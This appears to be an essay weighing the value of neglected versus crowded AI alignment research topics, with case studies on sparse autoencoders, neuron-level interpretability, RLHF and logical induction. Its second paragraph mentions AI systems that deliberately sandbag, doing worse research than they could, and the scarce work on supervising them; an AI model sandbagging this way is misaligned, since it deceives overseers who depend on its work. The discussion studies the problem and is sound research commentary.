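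Agents are probably most useful where their results are easy to check. Researchers can test whether an attack on a model works, and software can check a formal proof. Agents are therefore well suited to testing, which is already crowded, and to the more mathematical parts of alignment theory, where very few people work. It is harder to check whether a definition of a safe agent captures what matters, so human judgement may remain scarce there even if agents can propose hundreds of definitions a day.

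Checking is particularly difficult in alignment because the AI systems doing the research may be the same ones whose alignment is in doubt. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, one of the works in Arb's review, concerns AI systems that deliberately do worse research than they could. Few people study how to supervise such systems. Arb estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and between 1 and 10 on having AI systems supervise the improvement of others. If AI agents take over much of the research, human effort could become scarcest on these topics.

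## Does the evidence carry over to neglected alignment topics?

Nobody has measured how much one more researcher adds to a neglected alignment topic compared with a popular one. People choosing between them have to rely on general arguments, findings from other sciences and a few well-known cases. These favour the neglected topic mainly when researchers avoid it for reasons mostly unrelated to its promise.

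### The argument for neglected topics

The claim is that if two alignment topics are equally important and equally tractable, one more researcher has more counterfactual impact by working on the less-studied one. This relies on diminishing marginal returns, as Feng explains on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Whether a researcher adds more by choosing the more neglected of two equally tractable topics depends largely on what "tractable" means. Effective altruists often define it as the progress that would come from a given percentage increase in effort. By that definition, the researcher almost automatically adds more to the neglected topic, because one person is a larger percentage of a small group. If "tractable" instead means the progress that the next researcher would make, the two topics are equally good choices, unless somebody else would soon have done the same work on one of them. The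 real disagreement is over whether small alignment topics offer as much progress per doubling of effort as large ones.

AE Studio, a software consultancy with a background in brain–computer interfaces, argued in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* (2023) that many small topics are worth exploring. It says alignment is at such an early stage that the popular agendas may be far from the best ones. It lists ten alternatives, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and using brain signals as feedback for training AI. In its simple model, 100 neglected approaches each have a 1 per cent chance of being crucial, independent of the others, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

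That figure is the chance that a crucial approach exists among the 100. A team that can explore only ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of exploring a crucial one. The chances are also probably not independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the approaches is any good, and that otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of being crucial. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 43 per cent. The same calculation applies to 100 untried ideas within popular topics, so it supports variety more than neglect.

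AE Studio now argues that alignment will last only if it also makes models more capable, because developers will then keep it as they improve their systems. Making models more capable would help a method spread, but companies already have a commercial reason to look for such methods, so someone else is more likely to find them.

In his 2024 post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that researchers who want counterfactual impact should learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One of his examples is Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and contained none of the theory's core ideas.

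A commenter replied that such cases are hard to verify, because rivals who were close may have given up once the discovery came out. Several scientists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance after they had gone unnoticed for decades, so Mendel's own work may have changed little. The commenter also pointed out that a small speed-up can be valuable if later discoveries depend on it. Suppose there is one important discovery a year, each is worth $1 billion a year, and each depends on the one before. Making one of them a year early then brings all the later ones forward too, which adds $1 billion every year.

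Wentworth's examples don't all come from neglected topics. One is special relativity, and Wentworth notes that Poincaré and Lorentz already had the mathematics. Einstein contributed a new interpretation of a problem that leading physicists were working on.

### Objections and replies

If other researchers are well informed and share the same goals, they will already be working where they can add the most. An extra person would then add about the same on every active topic, and the empty topics would be those where even the first person would add less. This objection has some force in alignment, where many people have similar aims and discuss their choices in public. But companies also want products and academics need publications. A topic that offers neither could stay small even if it is promising, so the reason a topic is neglected is better evidence of its promise than its size is.

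Starting from nothing also takes a lot of effort. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum writer saulius describes coming to this view after looking at almost untouched problems in animal welfare, such as the treatment of baitfish. The first people to work on such a problem have to fill the gap in knowledge with no earlier work to build on. A popular alignment topic, by contrast, has software and trained models that a newcomer can use on the first day, and enough people to check important results.

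Advocates can reply that the set-up work is itself a contribution, since the second and third researchers won't have to repeat it. AE Studio also chose topics close to what its staff already knew, which reduces the set-up work. That second defence applies to a neuroscientist who takes up a neglected topic in neuroscience, but not to someone who picks a topic only because it is neglected.

*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that solving some problems, possibly including safe AI, may be valuable only if the solution is complete, in which case partial progress is worth nothing by itself. This objection is weaker when nobody knows how hard the problem is, because an extra researcher still adds more to the chance of a complete solution where few have tried. But if a solution is known to need 50 people working together, a topic with three researchers is a poor choice for a fourth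 unless others follow.

Research can also do harm. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, proposes judging agendas by their risks as well as their importance, neglectedness and tractability. If a neglected approach is more likely to make AI dangerous than safe, a large counterfactual impact is a reason not to work on it. In the comments on AE Studio's post, a member of its team agreed that some approaches are neglected for good reason. The team also argued that so many people are already making AI more capable that any accidental contribution from its own work would be small.

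### How well do the findings from other sciences transfer?

The slow turnover of leading papers in large fields could well occur in the crowded parts of alignment, where papers compete with other machine learning papers for the same overloaded readers. But most alignment topics are far smaller than the fields Chu and Evans studied, and researchers can reach their colleagues through a forum post without having to write one of the field's leading papers. Turnover also matters less if the aim is safer systems, because a developer can adopt a method that few people cite.

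Alignment research borrows from neuroscience, economics and logic, so unusual combinations of earlier work are easy to find. But evidence that papers with such combinations get more citations is only a weak reason to expect them to make AI safer. Highly novel papers also took about four years to pull ahead in citations, so if powerful AI systems arrive sooner than that, their developers may not notice the work in time.

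Evidence from the arrival of Soviet mathematicians transfers poorly to alignment. Their American colleagues seem to have suffered largely because the number of university posts hardly grew, whereas alignment research has been expanding. Evidence from the deaths of leading life scientists may be more relevant, because it showed that outsiders stay away from small subfields that one eminent person dominates. An alignment agenda that only three people work on could easily have this problem, and a newcomer who disagrees with its founder may find few readers.

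Researchers are likely to race for priority on popular alignment topics, and company secrecy makes these races hard to predict. A result that arrives three months early makes little difference to most of biology, but in alignment it could matter a great deal if a company is about to release a dangerous model. Racing may therefore waste less in alignment than in structural biology, but a rushed mistake could do more damage. Informal publication helps because researchers can post a correction or a negative result without waiting for a journal.

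The penalty for moving to a distant subject probably carries over to the extent that it comes from missing expertise. An engineer who trains language models would need a long time to contribute to a mathematical theory of agency, and a short deadline means that each year of study takes up more of the available time. The loss of reputation matters less, because many people who publish on AI safety are new to it.

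### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a model is using. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

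A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on another model's internal activity. It takes a list of activations, x, converts it into a longer list of "features", c, and uses these to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept.

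Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an early report on the method in 2022. The next September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to two small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their five-person team included members of a training programme and small non-profit groups. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), a team of 24 at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and acknowledged that others had investigated the approach independently.

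So even on a tiny topic, the first of these papers seems to have brought the main result forward by only a few weeks. The papers weren't pure duplicates, since Anthropic's model had a single layer, while Cunningham and colleagues studied models with many layers and found that the features' advantage in interpretability nearly vanished in the last layer. Each paper also made the other more credible.

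The topic then quickly became crowded. A later review comment on *Towards Monosemanticity* describes sparse autoencoders as one of the most important recent developments in the field and gives that paper much of the credit. Google DeepMind released a set of trained autoencoders, which saved other researchers a large initial cost. By 2025, between 50 and 100 people were working on such methods, and many of their papers proposed a new variant.

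There were early warnings. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Yet in February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that few studies had reported the method failing to help with practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers compared the method with a strong alternative.

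Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, detected them almost perfectly. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. The team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

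This history supports both sides. Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to change their direction, and that several other teams' negative results helped persuade them. A topic with one team would not have had those checks. They also published the work as informal notes because they didn't think it suited a paper, which shows the benefit of a field that accepts them. But these tests came about a year and a half after the 2023 papers. Someone who joined in 2024 to build another variant probably added little, while someone who joined to compare the method with simple classifiers, a neglected question within this crowded topic, could have saved many people a lot of time.

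### The return to neurons

While most of the field moved to autoencoders, a few researchers kept studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons. One early piece of that evidence was a group of neurons in an image model that seemed to contain a car detector hidden among dog detectors. Cammarata, who helped find it in 2019, now thinks that nothing in the model uses the supposed car signal, and knows of no second published example of the right kind.

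Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

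It is too early to conclude that neurons are the better unit of analysis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on added error. In one family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs. Neurons also have some trouble with the kind of test that autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers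 trained on labelled examples.

Meanwhile, work on autoencoders continues. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposed another change to their training in April.

If Cammarata is right, many researchers left a good topic because of a mistake. But they may also have had good reasons in 2023 that no longer apply. Cammarata says newer model designs happen to be easier to interpret, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to investigate neurons in a way that wasn't possible in 2023. A topic that people abandoned several years ago may therefore be worth revisiting even if they were right to abandon it.

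### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020, when it was a small alignment topic. It became a standard way to train chatbots, and the early work was very successful whether measured by citations or users.

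RLHF's effect on safety is much less clear. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by the decision to work on it but doesn't regard all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He also argues that RLHF had little commercial importance at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A critic in the comments disagrees, calling RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimates that this success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

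Another commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* doubts that the early work made such a difference. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and the commenter thinks a team with its interests would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

If someone else would have done the same work later, the researchers who did it first are responsible for less of both its harm and its benefit. If another team would have developed RLHF a year later, the early researchers brought both the safety lessons and the commercial boom forward by at most a year. Blaming them for the whole boom or crediting them with all the safety benefits assumes that nobody else would have found a substitute. The year could still matter, since it may have given alignment researchers more experience with the method but left them less time before more powerful models arrived.

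### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has neither proved nor disproved. Standard probability theory doesn't solve it because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, published an algorithm called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets those prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

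The algorithm is a theoretical advance, but much too slow to use. Few people were working on the problem, so the team may have brought the result forward by years, compared with weeks for the first sparse autoencoder paper of 2023. But the algorithm has had no obvious effect on the safety of deployed systems. The topic may have stayed small because researchers correctly judged that it would not help in time, or because theory of this kind takes decades to become useful.

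These three cases are easy to recount because each left a clear public record, and two of them became famous. They leave out topics that one person tried for six months and dropped without writing anything, which could be the most common outcome. They also lack a comparison group, since nobody knows what Cunningham, Christiano or Garrabrant would have achieved on another topic. The cases can show that a small topic may produce a race, or that a successful one may do harm, but not how often either happens.

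### A numerical comparison

Suppose that topic A has 200 researchers and a 50 per cent chance of mattering for the safety of future AI, while topic B has 20 researchers and a 10 per cent chance. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer's expected contribution is proportional to the chance of mattering divided by the effort so far. That gives 0.5/200, or 0.0025, for A and 0.1/20, or 0.005, for B, so a newcomer can expect to contribute twice as much by working on B, even though B is less likely to matter.

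This assumes the topics are the same age, would be equally valuable if they turned out to matter, and offer the same progress for each doubling of effort. It also assumes the newcomer would be equally productive in both. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of joining B, relative to A |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 |
| A doubling of effort achieves three times as much in A | 0.67 |
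| A is 5 years old and B is 20, with constant staff | 0.5 |
| The newcomer is 30 per cent as productive in B | 0.6 |
| Companies have always had 30 more people on B, working in secret | 0.8 |
| The newcomer must spend two of the five years before a deadline learning B | 1.2 |

B is the worse choice only if such differences together cut its value by more than half, which two moderate ones can do. For example, if the newcomer loses two of the five years and is 70 per cent as productive in the other three, B is worth 0.84 times as much as A.

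B's advantage also depends on returns falling as steeply as a logarithm implies. If progress is instead proportional to effort raised to the power of 3/4, joining B is worth only 0.36 times as much as joining A. Under this type of law, B is better only if the power is below about 0.3, meaning that doubling a topic's effort raises its total progress by less than about 23 per cent.

Even with logarithmic returns, B is the worse choice if its chance of mattering is 4 per cent instead of 10, and nobody can estimate an alignment topic's chance of mattering that precisely.
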